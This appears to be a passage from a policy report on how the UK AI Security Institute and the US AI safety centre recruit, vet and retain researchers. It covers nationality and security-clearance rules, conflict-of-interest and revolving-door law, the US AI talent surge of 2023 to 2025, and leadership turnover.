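
The policy doesn't cover every technical vacancy. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for research scientists, at salaries of up to £135,000, but applied the ordinary nationality rules and offered no visa sponsorship. Xander Davies, the American who leads one of the institute's testing teams, might not have been eligible for these jobs.

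The American rule is much simpler. NIST requires US citizenship for any job at the centre, which excludes foreigners, even those who have worked at OpenAI for ten years. A foreign academic may still be able to work with the centre as a guest researcher.

It is hard to measure what share of AI researchers the citizenship rule excludes, because AI companies don't routinely publish their researchers' nationalities. Studies of AI researchers' origins often use the country of their first degree, which would overstate the share because many people who earned that degree abroad have since become American citizens.

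### Security vetting

Some AISI posts need a formal clearance on top of the basic checks every recruit goes through. The table shows the checks for each level of clearance, as listed in the government's *National security vetting* guidance, and the residence that AISI says each level usually requires.

| Level | Main checks | What it allows | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Everyday government information | None stated |
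| Counter Terrorist Check | Adds a security questionnaire, spent convictions and Security Service (MI5) records | Posts close to people, sites or information at risk from terrorism | At least 2 years |
| Security Check | Adds credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET material | At least 2 years |
| Developed Vetting | Adds a full review of finances, a detailed interview and usually interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | At least 10 years |

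The residence rules presumably exist because British records contain little about new arrivals. They fit badly with AISI's 24-month appointments. An engineer who moves from San Francisco could start in a post without vetting, but would usually qualify for a Security Check only as the appointment ended, and for Developed Vetting about eight years later.

For sensitive posts, the British rules may therefore exclude more of the field than American citizenship does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 researchers in the world could do a particular testing job, and that:

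- 45 are US citizens
- 15 have lived in Britain for the past two years
- five have lived there for the past ten

Of the 100 hypothetical researchers, the US centre could consider 45. AISI could consider nearly all of them for a post without vetting, 15 for one that needed a Security Check and five for one that needed Developed Vetting. The real numbers are unknown, but the order of these figures is plausible because most leading AI companies are based in California.

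AISI can partly avoid this problem by dividing the work. A newly arrived engineer can build the software that runs a test, and a cleared colleague can compare the results with secret information about weapons. The US centre has less reason to do this, because all its employees are citizens, which American clearances normally require.

### Owning shares in the company under test

In April 2026 AISI published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Security experts cited the results widely, according to The New York Times. A tester who owned Anthropic shares could have gained or lost money from the findings, because proof that a model is very good at hacking might have impressed customers or alarmed regulators. Either possibility would have given outsiders a reason to doubt the test.

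In the United States, working on such a test could be a crime. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter if they know it will directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* explains how this applies to shares. The law covers both matters involving particular companies and policies aimed at a small, identifiable group, which would probably include rules for developers of frontier models. It does not cover broad policy that affects many different interests. Shares owned by a spouse or minor child count as the employee's own.

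Small holdings of listed shares can be exempt, but unlisted shares never are, "regardless of their value". Before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, even one of its shares could therefore keep an American official from taking part in a test of Claude. A small holding may now be exempt. Technology companies often pay staff with options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and these are still not exempt. A recruit who forfeits unvested options on leaving the company no longer has a conflict over them.

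An official with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves from the work. This suits somebody with shares in one supplier among hundreds, but it is much less useful for a tester because a few companies make nearly all the models worth testing. AISI could move a tester to another company's model, but the smaller American centre might have nobody to take over. An agency can also waive the rule for an individual, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996) notes. If a tester has a large stake, though, a waiver would leave the doubt about the results in place.

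The remaining remedy is divestment, or selling the shares. American officials can postpone the capital gains tax if they get a certificate of divestiture before selling and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. On a gain of $1 million taxed at 20%, that would defer $200,000 in tax. Special government employees, the part-time advisers described in the previous section, can't use this relief.

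A company might let a departing researcher's shares vest early to help them. In a companion guide on corporate employment, the Office of Government Ethics warns that this can be an illegal supplement to a federal salary if it happens after the person joins the government. Early vesting worth more than $10,000 can also bar the official from matters involving the company for two years, whenever it happens. The main way to avoid these problems is for the company to treat people who leave for government no better than others who leave.

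For a year after leaving a company, even an official who has sold all their holdings normally needs permission to work on a matter involving that company if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. A former Anthropic engineer might need permission to test Claude, the model they understand best, for half of a two-year tour. The rule also applies to the current employer of an official's spouse, which could easily matter in a field this small. The US government removed one AI researcher, Collin Burns, from his job altogether over his former employer.

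### What Ian Hogarth gave up

Britain handles conflicts of interest mainly through codes of conduct and individual agreements. DSIT's appointees must declare their own interests and those of close family, which the department publishes in registers. The registers cover board members and people appointed by ministers but not the engineers who run AISI's tests, so outsiders can't check what those engineers own.

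The best-documented case is AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* summarises his agreement with the department's top official, which took effect in June 2023. Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, the AI safety company Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. He sold the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department considered outside the taskforce's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his investment in Stability AI.

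Hogarth also promised to take no part in buying decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at his venture capital fund, Plural, but withdrew from its decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

Hogarth's agreement fixed the sale price of his shares at their value when he became chair, even if they were worth more when he sold. American officials can sell at the market price. The British condition is harsher, but it prevented Hogarth from profiting on the shares through anything he did or learned in the job.

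The register omits the size of his Anthropic stake, so the table follows the earlier example of $100,000 of shares until the company's stock market listing. The last column assumes that new shares issued to others halved the holder's percentage stake.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Stake, if its percentage stayed the same | Stake, if its percentage halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of 2023 | About $4 billion | $100,000 | n/a |
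| May 2026 | Possibly $900 billion | $22.5 million | $11.3 million |
| 18 November 2026, price set for listing | $1.5 trillion | $37.5 million | $18.8 million |
| 19 November 2026, first trading | Over $2 trillion | Over $50 million | Over $25 million |

The first two valuations come from The New York Times. The third comes from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), and the last, which held only briefly, comes from *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Hogarth sold at a June 2023 price, so his own multiple would be slightly different.

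Hogarth told The New York Times that the decision had been "expensive" but right, and that it was not trivial for somebody with a mortgage. Even on the more cautious assumption, $100,000 of shares would have been worth about 96 years' pay at AISI's highest technical level by the time of the listing, though he might have sold them early anyway.

Anthropic's listing may make it easier for governments to recruit its employees. They will be able to sell their shares on an open market once any restrictions on early sales expire, and some will be rich enough to live on a government salary. They will also have less to gain by staying, because a company worth over $1 trillion cannot grow another 375-fold.

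### Taking a company job afterwards

Divestment does not address conflicts of interest over a tester's next job. The British *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which also cover fixed-term staff, apply for two years after someone leaves the senior civil service and normally for one year after a more junior post. Staff below the top grades need permission to take a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service or have seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. An AISI tester who has worked on several companies' unreleased models would probably meet both conditions.

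The department can approve the job, impose a wait of up to two years, or forbid the person to lobby the government for their new employer. It can sometimes pay them while they wait. *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025) announced that the Civil Service Commission would take over advice on the most senior cases that October. It would take over from a committee whose former chair, Eric Pickles, had called the committee "next to useless", according to *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025).

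In practice, DSIT has been lenient. Of the ten departures it listed between January 2025 and March 2026, two were to Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined the company's external affairs team 18 days after leaving. DSIT told her to avoid contact with the government for three months and not to lobby for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but let her work on the company's agreement with the government. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT's main restriction was that he not use privileged information.

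Neither is listed as coming from AISI. But departments publish these decisions only for senior civil servants and their equivalents, so most moves by AISI's engineers would not appear.

The American rules also allow officials to leave for jobs at companies. While negotiating for a job, officials must stand aside from matters that affect the prospective employer. After they leave, another criminal law permanently forbids them to represent a new employer to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled personally. They can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes.

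Senior figures have attracted more attention. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, applied in 2025 to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025). Matt Clifford, who helped build the original taskforce and joined AISI's advisory board, took a job at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked when recusal would not be enough. Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* found no evidence that he had acted improperly.

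### Whether the traffic does harm

Movement from companies into government is easier to defend than the reverse, since AISI could hardly have started without it. The usual objection is that recruits bring their old employers' assumptions. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) argued from the members' backgrounds that private interests might unduly influence the group. Backgrounds alone are weak evidence of bias, but Geoffrey Irving has since described something like it in himself. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he wrote that he had arrived from Google DeepMind with "AI lab blinders on", believing that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, which he came to think was wrong. He also used his technical knowledge within days of arriving, when officials asked him to check the wording of safety commitments that companies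 were to make at a summit in Seoul.

Government testers who move to AI companies can also spread useful knowledge. They can show a company how to find dangerous abilities earlier, and may take its safety problems more seriously than colleagues who have never worked outside the industry. But they also know which tests the government runs and where those tests are weak, and may know things about rival companies' unreleased models. A promise not to use this information is hard to enforce, because nobody can tell whether a former official is drawing on it when designing a training run.

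A three-month wait would be a reasonable compromise for testers who have seen rivals' secrets, since knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date quickly. Paying somebody at AISI's top technical level for those three months would cost DSIT about £36,000. A much longer ban would make it harder to recruit people for two-year appointments, because they would have to worry about their next job before accepting this one.

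The case for stricter rules would be stronger if AISI gained formal powers. It has none yet, but Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" amid louder calls for regulation. If a tester's report could delay a product worth billions, the company would have far more to gain from that tester's goodwill, and could seek it cheaply by offering the tester a job.

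## Hiring across many agencies at once: the US AI talent surge, 2023 to 2025

AISI and the US centre recruited specialists for their own teams, whereas in the AI talent surge the Biden administration tried to recruit AI staff for the whole federal government. By October 2024, a year after the surge began, agencies had hired more than 250 people. Probably fewer than 20 were frontier researchers, because most agencies wanted people who could apply existing AI or write rules for it.

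### What Biden ordered

The hiring provisions of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) mostly set deadlines. Within 45 days of 30 October 2023, the president's science and budget offices had to decide where the government most needed AI staff. OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed direct-hire authority for AI posts, 90 days to organise joint recruitment for several agencies, and 120 days to explain which extra payments agencies could already offer.

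Biden set no target for the number of recruits, and his order provided no funding. Agencies had to pay new staff from their existing budgets unless Congress gave them more money.

The order covered "AI and AI-enabling" staff, whom the White House budget office defined broadly as people whose work is important for using AI successfully and responsibly. The definition includes a lawyer who checks an algorithm for bias and a recruiter who hires engineers.

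Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy convened an AI and Tech Talent Task Force to speed up and track the hiring. Its members came from OPM, the White House, councils of agency officials, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings, purchasing and shared technology to other agencies. The task force did not employ the recruits. In its 2024 report to Biden, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, the task force asked Congress for money, including $20 million for AI and technology staff at the US Digital Service and $8 million for digital teams at 11 agencies.

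### One website and one shared list

The administration opened a single web page, ai.gov/apply, for people who wanted AI jobs in government. By February 2024, the page had sent about 2,300 applications to four technology programmes, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). Two of those programmes reported over 2,500 applications in the fortnight after Biden signed the order, so many applicants must have used other routes.

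The joint recruitment was a bigger change. Normally, nine agencies that want data scientists write nine adverts and may assess the same applicant nine times. In pooled hiring they share one advert, one assessment and one list of qualified candidates. For the surge, it worked like this:

1. Ten specialists from nine agencies met to agree what a data scientist's job involved and which skills to test.
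2. OPM advertised the job on USAJOBS in January 2024.
3. Applicants took skills-based assessments, and those who qualified could agree to share their applications with other agencies.
4. An agency with a vacancy asked OPM for the list and chose somebody from it.

OPM's *Cross Gov Data Scientist Talent Pool Request Form* (2025) let an agency get the list of candidates before it had graded its own post, as long as it finished grading before choosing anyone. Two slow steps could therefore run at the same time.

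GAO described the pool but did not report how many data scientists agencies hired from it. OPM's wider target, set out in *Streamline the hiring experience through the use of pooled/shared hiring actions*, was 28 pooled recruitments and 700 hires across all occupations by September 2025. Each recruitment would average 25 hires, spread over several agencies.

The task force also supported online job fairs, where some recruiters made tentative offers on the spot. At a general technology fair in autumn 2023, 32 federal agencies advertised about 100 roles and later made over 100 hires. The task force counted just over 800 technologists at a fair for AI staff in April 2024. OPM later reported more than 1,700 registered attendees for the same fair, so perhaps half of those who registered came. Over 2,000 people registered for the October 2024 fair, and about 3,400 were on the waiting list.

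### The three technology programmes

The order also gave a role to three existing programmes that brought technologists into government. The US Digital Service, founded in 2014 and part of the White House budget office, had over 200 staff who helped agencies repair and modernise public services. GSA ran the other two. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, created in 2012, placed senior advisers in agencies for a year. The US Digital Corps, which the Biden administration had started, gave people early in their careers a two-year fellowship that led to a permanent federal job.

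The task force's figures for each route, as of the end of March 2024, were:

| Route | Rise in AI applicants | AI and AI-enabling hires since the order | Planned, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | About 200% | Over 150 | None given |
| Total | About 288% | Over 172 | Over 72 |

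The 288% increase means that nearly four times as many people applied as before. The task force compared applications to the technology programmes in the month after the order, when publicity was at its height, with earlier recruitment rounds that may have been quite different. The Digital Service had probably received very few AI applications before, which would explain its very large percentage increase. Technology companies had also laid off many staff in 2023, which may have added to the applications. Interest continued into 2024, when about twice as many people applied for federal AI jobs from January to March as in similar periods of the previous two years.

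The Digital Service attracted 3,109 applicants, of whom 507 had AI or AI-enabling skills. It planned to hire about eight of those 507. Many of them may not have been good enough, but the government still seems to have had a greater shortage of posts than of willing applicants for this kind of work. Jennifer Anastasoff, who helped found the Digital Service and later ran a group that promotes technology hiring, told Government Executive that people with these skills want to join the government but get lost in its hiring process.

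### Counting the hires

The figure usually quoted for the end of March 2024, over 150 hires, covers only people whom agencies recruited themselves. The programmes had brought in another 22, and the task force expected that total to reach 94 by the summer. The budget office mistakenly told GAO that the government would hire 94 more people, rather than 72.

On 26 July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported over 200 hires, including people hired for national security work. By 30 October, the government had hired over 250 "AI practitioners", according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). More than 30 of them belonged to a new AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, which was aiming for 50.

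Hiring seems to have slowed sharply after the first few months. The government hired about 34 people a month up to the end of March and about 11 a month from April to October. If the three programmes met their summer plans, they account for nearly all of the later growth, and agencies' own recruitment had almost stopped. The White House may also have used a stricter definition in October, or the programmes may have fallen short of their plans.

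Civilian agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by the end of September 2025, and said they would need another 350. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* described the government as nearly halfway to 500, but the task force's figure excluded people already hired. Agencies would have had to recruit about 38 people a month to meet the target. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the deadline.

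The task force left the Defense Department's much larger hiring plans out of the 500. The department intended to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by the end of fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by the end of fiscal year 2025. It reported these plans itself, under the same broad definition. If it had made even a tenth of the hires planned for 2024 and the White House had counted them, they would have equaled the whole October total.

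About 30% of AI job postings used direct-hire authority. That is lower than one might expect, since the authority was meant to speed up this kind of hiring, but OPM did not grant it for most of the jobs until two months after the order. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which analyzed federal job listings since 2016, found a similar share. Nearly 33% of AI listings used some form of faster hiring, compared with 17% of other technical listings. Neither figure measures the share of people hired this way, because an agency can fill several jobs from one posting.

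### What the recruits worked on

The recruits mostly helped agencies use AI and set rules for its use. Some wrote the government's own AI policy, and others advised on using AI to make the electricity grid more resilient or to speed up construction permits. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reported that recruits also looked for ways to cut waiting times at the Social Security Administration, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. The Homeland Security recruits were to work on problems such as airport queues, border security and online child abuse.

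This work was useful, and some of it could affect millions of people, but it seldom required someone who could judge a company's tests of an unreleased model. When officials mentioned that job, they described it as work still to come. In June 2024 Mulligan, a senior White House technology official, wrote that the new employees "will be working to ensure" that powerful models were safe, after listing what others had already done.

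The task force's report does not break the hires down by occupation, so any estimate is rough. The best clue is its forecast of 35 AI-specific and 51 AI-enabling fellows for GSA's two fellowship programmes in 2024. If the proportions were the same across the whole surge, about 100 of the 250 recruits were in AI-specific roles and about 150 in AI-enabling ones.

Few of those 100 can have been frontier researchers. The US AI Safety Institute was their most likely employer, and it was tiny. The British institute had about ten times its budget and still had only just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. The American institute is therefore unlikely to have hired more than 20 during the surge, and the White House may not have counted all of them. A plausible division of the 250 is:

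- about 10 frontier researchers
- about 130 data scientists and software engineers
- about 50 product and programme managers
- about 60 policy, legal and recruitment staff

The figure for data scientists and engineers is higher than 100 because many engineers would count as AI-enabling. The last two figures are rough guesses, and either could easily be wrong by 30. But there was certainly a non-technical group. Alder reported in FedScoop that one of the hiring authorities OPM issued in December 2023 was for posts that were not technical AI jobs.

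Agencies hired few frontier researchers, partly by choice. The task force's three priorities were using AI in government, building the capacity to regulate it, and supporting American research. An agency that wants to shorten the queue for disability benefits is right to hire a good product manager instead of an expert on training language models.

### Thirteen requirements, all met

In September 2024 GAO reported that agencies had "fully implemented" all 13 of the requirements it examined, seven of which concerned hiring. GAO had chosen these 13 from the more than 100 in the order because they were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Its auditors compared each requirement with documents such as memos and draft guidance, and interviewed the officials responsible.

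This was a reasonable way to check whether agencies had followed Biden's instructions, but the government could in principle have met all seven hiring requirements without appointing anybody. The requirements were to identify priorities, convene the task force, start carrying out recruitment plans, review hiring rules, consider temporary appointments, coordinate a pooled recruitment and issue guidance on pay.

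One of the other six requirements could be met by discussion alone. The Technology Modernization Board, which helps decide which agency technology projects get money from a central fund, had to consider giving priority to AI. GAO passed it because, according to GSA officials, its members had "verbally considered" the idea at two meetings. The board did then act on the idea. Brookings reported that the fund went on to support $51 million of AI projects, including $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. That $10 million is about equal to the centre's entire funding in 2026, as reported by The New York Times, and it may have done more for frontier testing than any of the hiring provisions.

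A survey by the task force came closer to measuring capability, though its results are rough because it had only 161 respondents, at 36 agencies. More than half thought their organisations lacked the right posts to build, manage or buy AI. About half had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build or test it, without which a skilled recruit can't do much.

The government also had no count of its existing AI workforce, so nobody could say how much 250 hires had increased it. A 2020 law, the AI in Government Act, required OPM to estimate how many AI-related jobs the government had, forecast how many it would need and create or update an official job category for them. In January 2024, Government Executive (2024) reported criticism of how OPM was carrying out that law. Daniel Ho, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, said that parts of the work were more than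 a year and a half overdue, and that without them the surge could become a "talent blip". The count would have been difficult, since OPM found that AI work was spread across nearly 30 job categories.

### Whether the hiring machinery was the real gain

Pat Tamburrino, the former Defense Department personnel chief and a supporter of the surge, called these totals "interesting" but told Government Executive that the important achievement was setting the government up to hire more efficiently in future. On this view, hiring the 250 recruits was a first use of tools that later administrations could reuse.

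The hiring tools outlasted the order. OPM kept the direct-hire authority for AI, and its form for requesting the shared list of data scientists is dated 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked the order. His administration has since adopted the same method for US Tech Force. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) describes how OPM assesses the applicants and agencies choose from a shared list. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, OPM also set up a shared list for project managers, and OPM's director called Tech Force a model for hiring across the government.

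The surge deserves only part of the credit, because many of these hiring methods are older. Congress passed a law in 2016 that helped agencies hire from each other's lists, and OPM extended direct hire to data scientists in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order. The surge gave agencies more practice with these methods and a reason to use them.

A better test is whether agencies kept hiring AI staff once the White House stopped pushing them to. According to Brookings, they posted 318 AI job listings in 2024, but only 160 between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The monthly rate fell to roughly 40% of its earlier level, even though the direct-hire authority remained in force. The later figure covers only full-time jobs, so the true fall may be smaller, and federal hiring as a whole also fell. Still, the authority plainly did not keep recruitment going by itself. Anastasoff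 had predicted something like this in July 2024, when she said that repealing the order would matter because it helps to have a president say that the hiring is important.

Moynihan argued in *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out* that discussions of better job titles, skills tests and shared lists had become disconnected from events. He has a point, since former officials told Bennett that most of the surge's recruits had lost their jobs by April 2025. A faster hiring process is much less useful if candidates expect to be dismissed, though an administration that wants to rebuild can still start from a working system.

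Shared hiring lists are least useful for recruiting frontier researchers. They work well when several agencies want data scientists with similar skills, but very few civilian agencies need someone to design tests for an unreleased model, and a general panel would struggle to assess the candidates. When CAISI advertised for such people, it wrote its own notice and technical questions, probably under a separate direct-hire authority. The surge also did not raise the federal pay ceiling. OPM had sent Congress proposals to raise the limits on several kinds of extra pay, and the task force endorsed them in April 2024, but only Congress could change the law.

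## Keeping researchers once they have joined

The White House counted the AI talent surge's recruits when they arrived, so its total of more than 250 doesn't show how long they stayed. Length of stay matters to a testing team because its members learn much of the work on the job. At the US centre, many of the known departures followed political changes in Washington, which makes ordinary turnover hard to see. It is easier to see at AISI, which has kept working under three prime ministers without mass dismissals.

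### What 24-month terms imply

To stay the same size, a team must replace a number of people each year equal to its size divided by the average stay in years. Suppose AISI has 100 researchers, all on 24-month terms, and renews none of them. It needs 100 ÷ 2 = 50 recruits a year. If half the researchers renew once for another 24 months, the average stay rises to three years and AISI needs about 33 recruits a year.

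Ordinary civil servants stay much longer. DSIT (2026) reported that 12.8% of its core staff left the department in the year to March 2026. At that rate, the average stay would be nearly eight years.

The table compares these patterns for a team of 100. Each person is assumed to lose three months to settling in and three to handing over, as in the earlier comparison of short and long stays.

| Pattern | Average stay | Replacements a year | Working time lost a year | Staff with over two years' experience |
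|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody renews | 2 years | 50 | 25 person-years | None |
| Half renew once | 3 years | 33 | 17 person-years | 33 |
| Everybody renews once | 4 years | 25 | 12.5 person-years | 50 |
| People leave at DSIT's rate | 7.8 years | 13 | 6 person-years | About 75 |

Without renewals, the team loses a quarter of its working time, and nobody on it was there when tests more than two years old were designed. Getting half the researchers to renew once solves much of the problem.

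AISI's real turnover won't be this regular. The institute does not publish how many of its technical staff are on fixed terms, and some who joined through open competition may be permanent. People on fixed terms can also leave early. If one in five left after a year and nobody renewed, the average stay would fall to 1.8 years and AISI would need 56 recruits a year just to stay the same size.

The 15 senior technical appointments on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list also end close together, between about April and October 2027, so AISI will have to decide within roughly six months what happens to all 15 people.

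### No published leaving rate

Neither AISI nor its parent department publishes the rate at which staff leave the institute. The rate can't be calculated from the institute's headcounts either, because a team can grow from 30 to 100 whether it loses few people or many.

The DSIT leaving rate of 12.8%, down from 13.6% the year before, covers the whole core department. About half of those who left, 6.3% of staff, quit the civil service altogether, so the rest presumably moved to other departments. Policy officials can make that move easily, but someone who tests unreleased AI models would find almost no equivalent job elsewhere in government and is therefore more likely to leave government.

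AISI is also too small to affect the departmental figure much. The core department had 3,648 staff in March 2026. If 50 of AISI's technical staff had left during the year, they would have accounted for 1.4 percentage points of the 12.8%, and ten would have accounted for 0.3, so the published rate is compatible with either number.

The UK Parliament record has two undated answers from ministers to MPs on staff turnover at DSIT, but neither gives separate figures for AISI. One gives about 100 joiners and 30 leavers in 2023–24, counting only staff on the department's payroll. The other gives a total of 148 leavers since the department's records began.

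Committee evidence does not seem to fill the gap. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne's committee wanted to discuss AI and the future of work, not AISI's staffing, but difficulty getting meetings will also make it hard for MPs to ask about turnover.

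DSIT's records of permission for outside jobs give a rough upper limit on how many AISI testers left for AI companies. A tester making that move would probably need permission, and the whole department received 33 applications in 2025–26. It approved all of them, 12 with conditions. If departing testers followed the rules, no more than 33 went to AI companies that year, and probably far fewer. It is therefore unlikely that half the technical team left for AI companies, but the loss could still have been damaging.

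### The senior departures of 2025 and 2026

AISI's leadership changed almost completely in little over a year. In August 2025 DSIT promoted Ollie Ilott, the founding director, to interim director general for AI. His government biography, *Ollie Ilott*, lists AISI among his new responsibilities. That month Keir Starmer also made Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, his adviser on AI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI.

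Both moves were signs of AISI's success. The government kept Ilott and Leung, but AISI lost one as its full-time head and had to share the other. The institute's closeness to the prime minister helps it recruit, but also makes it easy for the prime minister to borrow its best people.

Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director in the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He stayed for about a year. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he was returning to GCHQ and quoted AISI's thanks to him for guiding it "through rapid growth". Temporary leadership may still have made it harder to keep researchers, since an interim director can't promise them much about the next two years.

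Geoffrey Irving, who had risen from research director to chief scientist, announced his departure by June 2026. In *Reflections on AISI* he gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a non-profit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job to date, said he had "mixed feelings" about leaving and planned to remain an adviser.

Leung gave up both her full-time roles at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office attributed this to "personal circumstances". She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a different body from the one Ian Hogarth chaired in 2023. She also accepted a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

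Brigit Goebelbecker, a less prominent leaver, had worked on AISI's strategy for two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that she would run it from October 2026.

None of these five went to a frontier AI company. Ilott and Beaumont stayed in government, Irving and Goebelbecker chose non-profits, and Leung combined government with a university post. These cases may not be representative, because organisations announce the moves of senior people, while an engineer can join OpenAI without anybody outside noticing. The two moves from DSIT to Anthropic described earlier show how quickly a department will let staff leave for a company. But the five cases do suggest that AISI also competes with non-profits. An AISI recruiter can tell somebody at a company that public service offers a better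 mission, but that argument is much weaker against a charity that works on the same risks.

Stated reasons for leaving also call for some caution, because people seldom criticise an employer they will continue to advise, and official announcements almost never mention discontent. Still, family reasons are plausible at an institute that recruits from abroad, since some of its American staff will eventually want to go home regardless of pay.

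### The new directors

The government replaced its departing leaders with people who already knew the institute. UKTN reported in August 2026 that the new director was Henry de Zoete, who had led the institute's setup as Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He left government with Sunak in July 2024 and became a visiting fellow at Oxford. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported his return as a part-time adviser in March 2026. A Labour government had rehired a former Conservative adviser, which is encouraging for anyone worried that a job at AISI will tie them to one party.

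Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce and later led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams as a deputy director. AISI was describing de Zoete and Burnikell as its directors by 30 November 2026, when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

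These appointments preserved a lot of knowledge about how AISI works, but they did not replace Irving. In June 2026 the institute had advertised for a Chief Research Officer, the director's scientific counterpart, but there seems to have been no public announcement of who got the job. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and political adviser, and Burnikell is a career civil servant. Burnikell has managed researchers, but a machine-learning specialist choosing between AISI and a company will probably want to know which eminent scientist they would work for.

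The advert for the director's job also asked the successful candidate to agree to stay for at least three years, though the AI Security Institute said this was an expectation and would not bind either side. Three years would be longer than any director had served, but only one year longer than the fixed terms of many staff.

### What AISI is doing to keep people

In July 2026 AISI advertised for a pay and reward lead, at a salary of £44,620, to work on retention and the technical talent allowance. AISI described these as "top priorities" for its director and chief technical officer. The lead would compare AISI's pay with the market, prepare individual cases for senior staff and develop "non-standard reward approaches", which AISI did not specify in the advert.

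The job is good evidence that AISI's leaders thought pay was affecting retention, though it doesn't show how many people had left because of pay. Beaumont and Leung, the two leaders who had made this a priority, had both given up their leadership posts by the end of September. De Zoete and Burnikell may well consider it a priority too, but they inherited the work before anyone had announced a result.

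AISI could offer retention payments, but their value depends on how many people they persuade to stay. Suppose ten engineers on £145,000 reach the end of their terms, and five would renew without a bonus. AISI offers £20,000 to everyone who renews, and two more stay because of it. The seven bonuses cost £140,000. Each extra renewal avoids six months lost to handover and settling in, worth £72,500 in salary, so the two save £145,000. AISI roughly breaks even, before counting any savings on recruitment. If the bonus persuaded only one engineer, AISI would lose money, because it would still be paying the five who would have renewed anyway. To set the payment well, AISI needs to know why people leave, and the new pay lead is supposed to collect that kind of evidence.

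The department has some precedent for paying more. DSIT reported that 13 employees earned more than its best-paid director in 2025–26, with the highest on £312,000. It did not identify them or say that any worked at AISI, whose published technical scale stops at £145,000.

AISI has also tried to make the work less frustrating. Its spring 2026 advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, makes one manager responsible for retention, performance reviews and the training of line managers. Staff receive feedback from senior colleagues, junior colleagues and peers, and panels compare ratings across teams to keep managers' standards roughly consistent. An operations team had already built a chatbot to answer internal questions and a central system for handling requests. AISI was setting up a second team to remove other obstacles in projects lasting four to eight weeks.

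These changes are modest, but small delays can matter a lot to somebody used to working at a technology company. A three-week wait for permission to install a program takes up about 3% of an engineer's 24-month term.

### Why people stay, and what could drive them out

Irving has given the fullest public account of why a senior researcher valued working at AISI. He found his colleagues unusually serious about AI and about doing good. He also liked seeing research affect policy and having access to senior officials who wanted to understand the technology. AISI's July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, offers the same access, as well as work with frontier developers.

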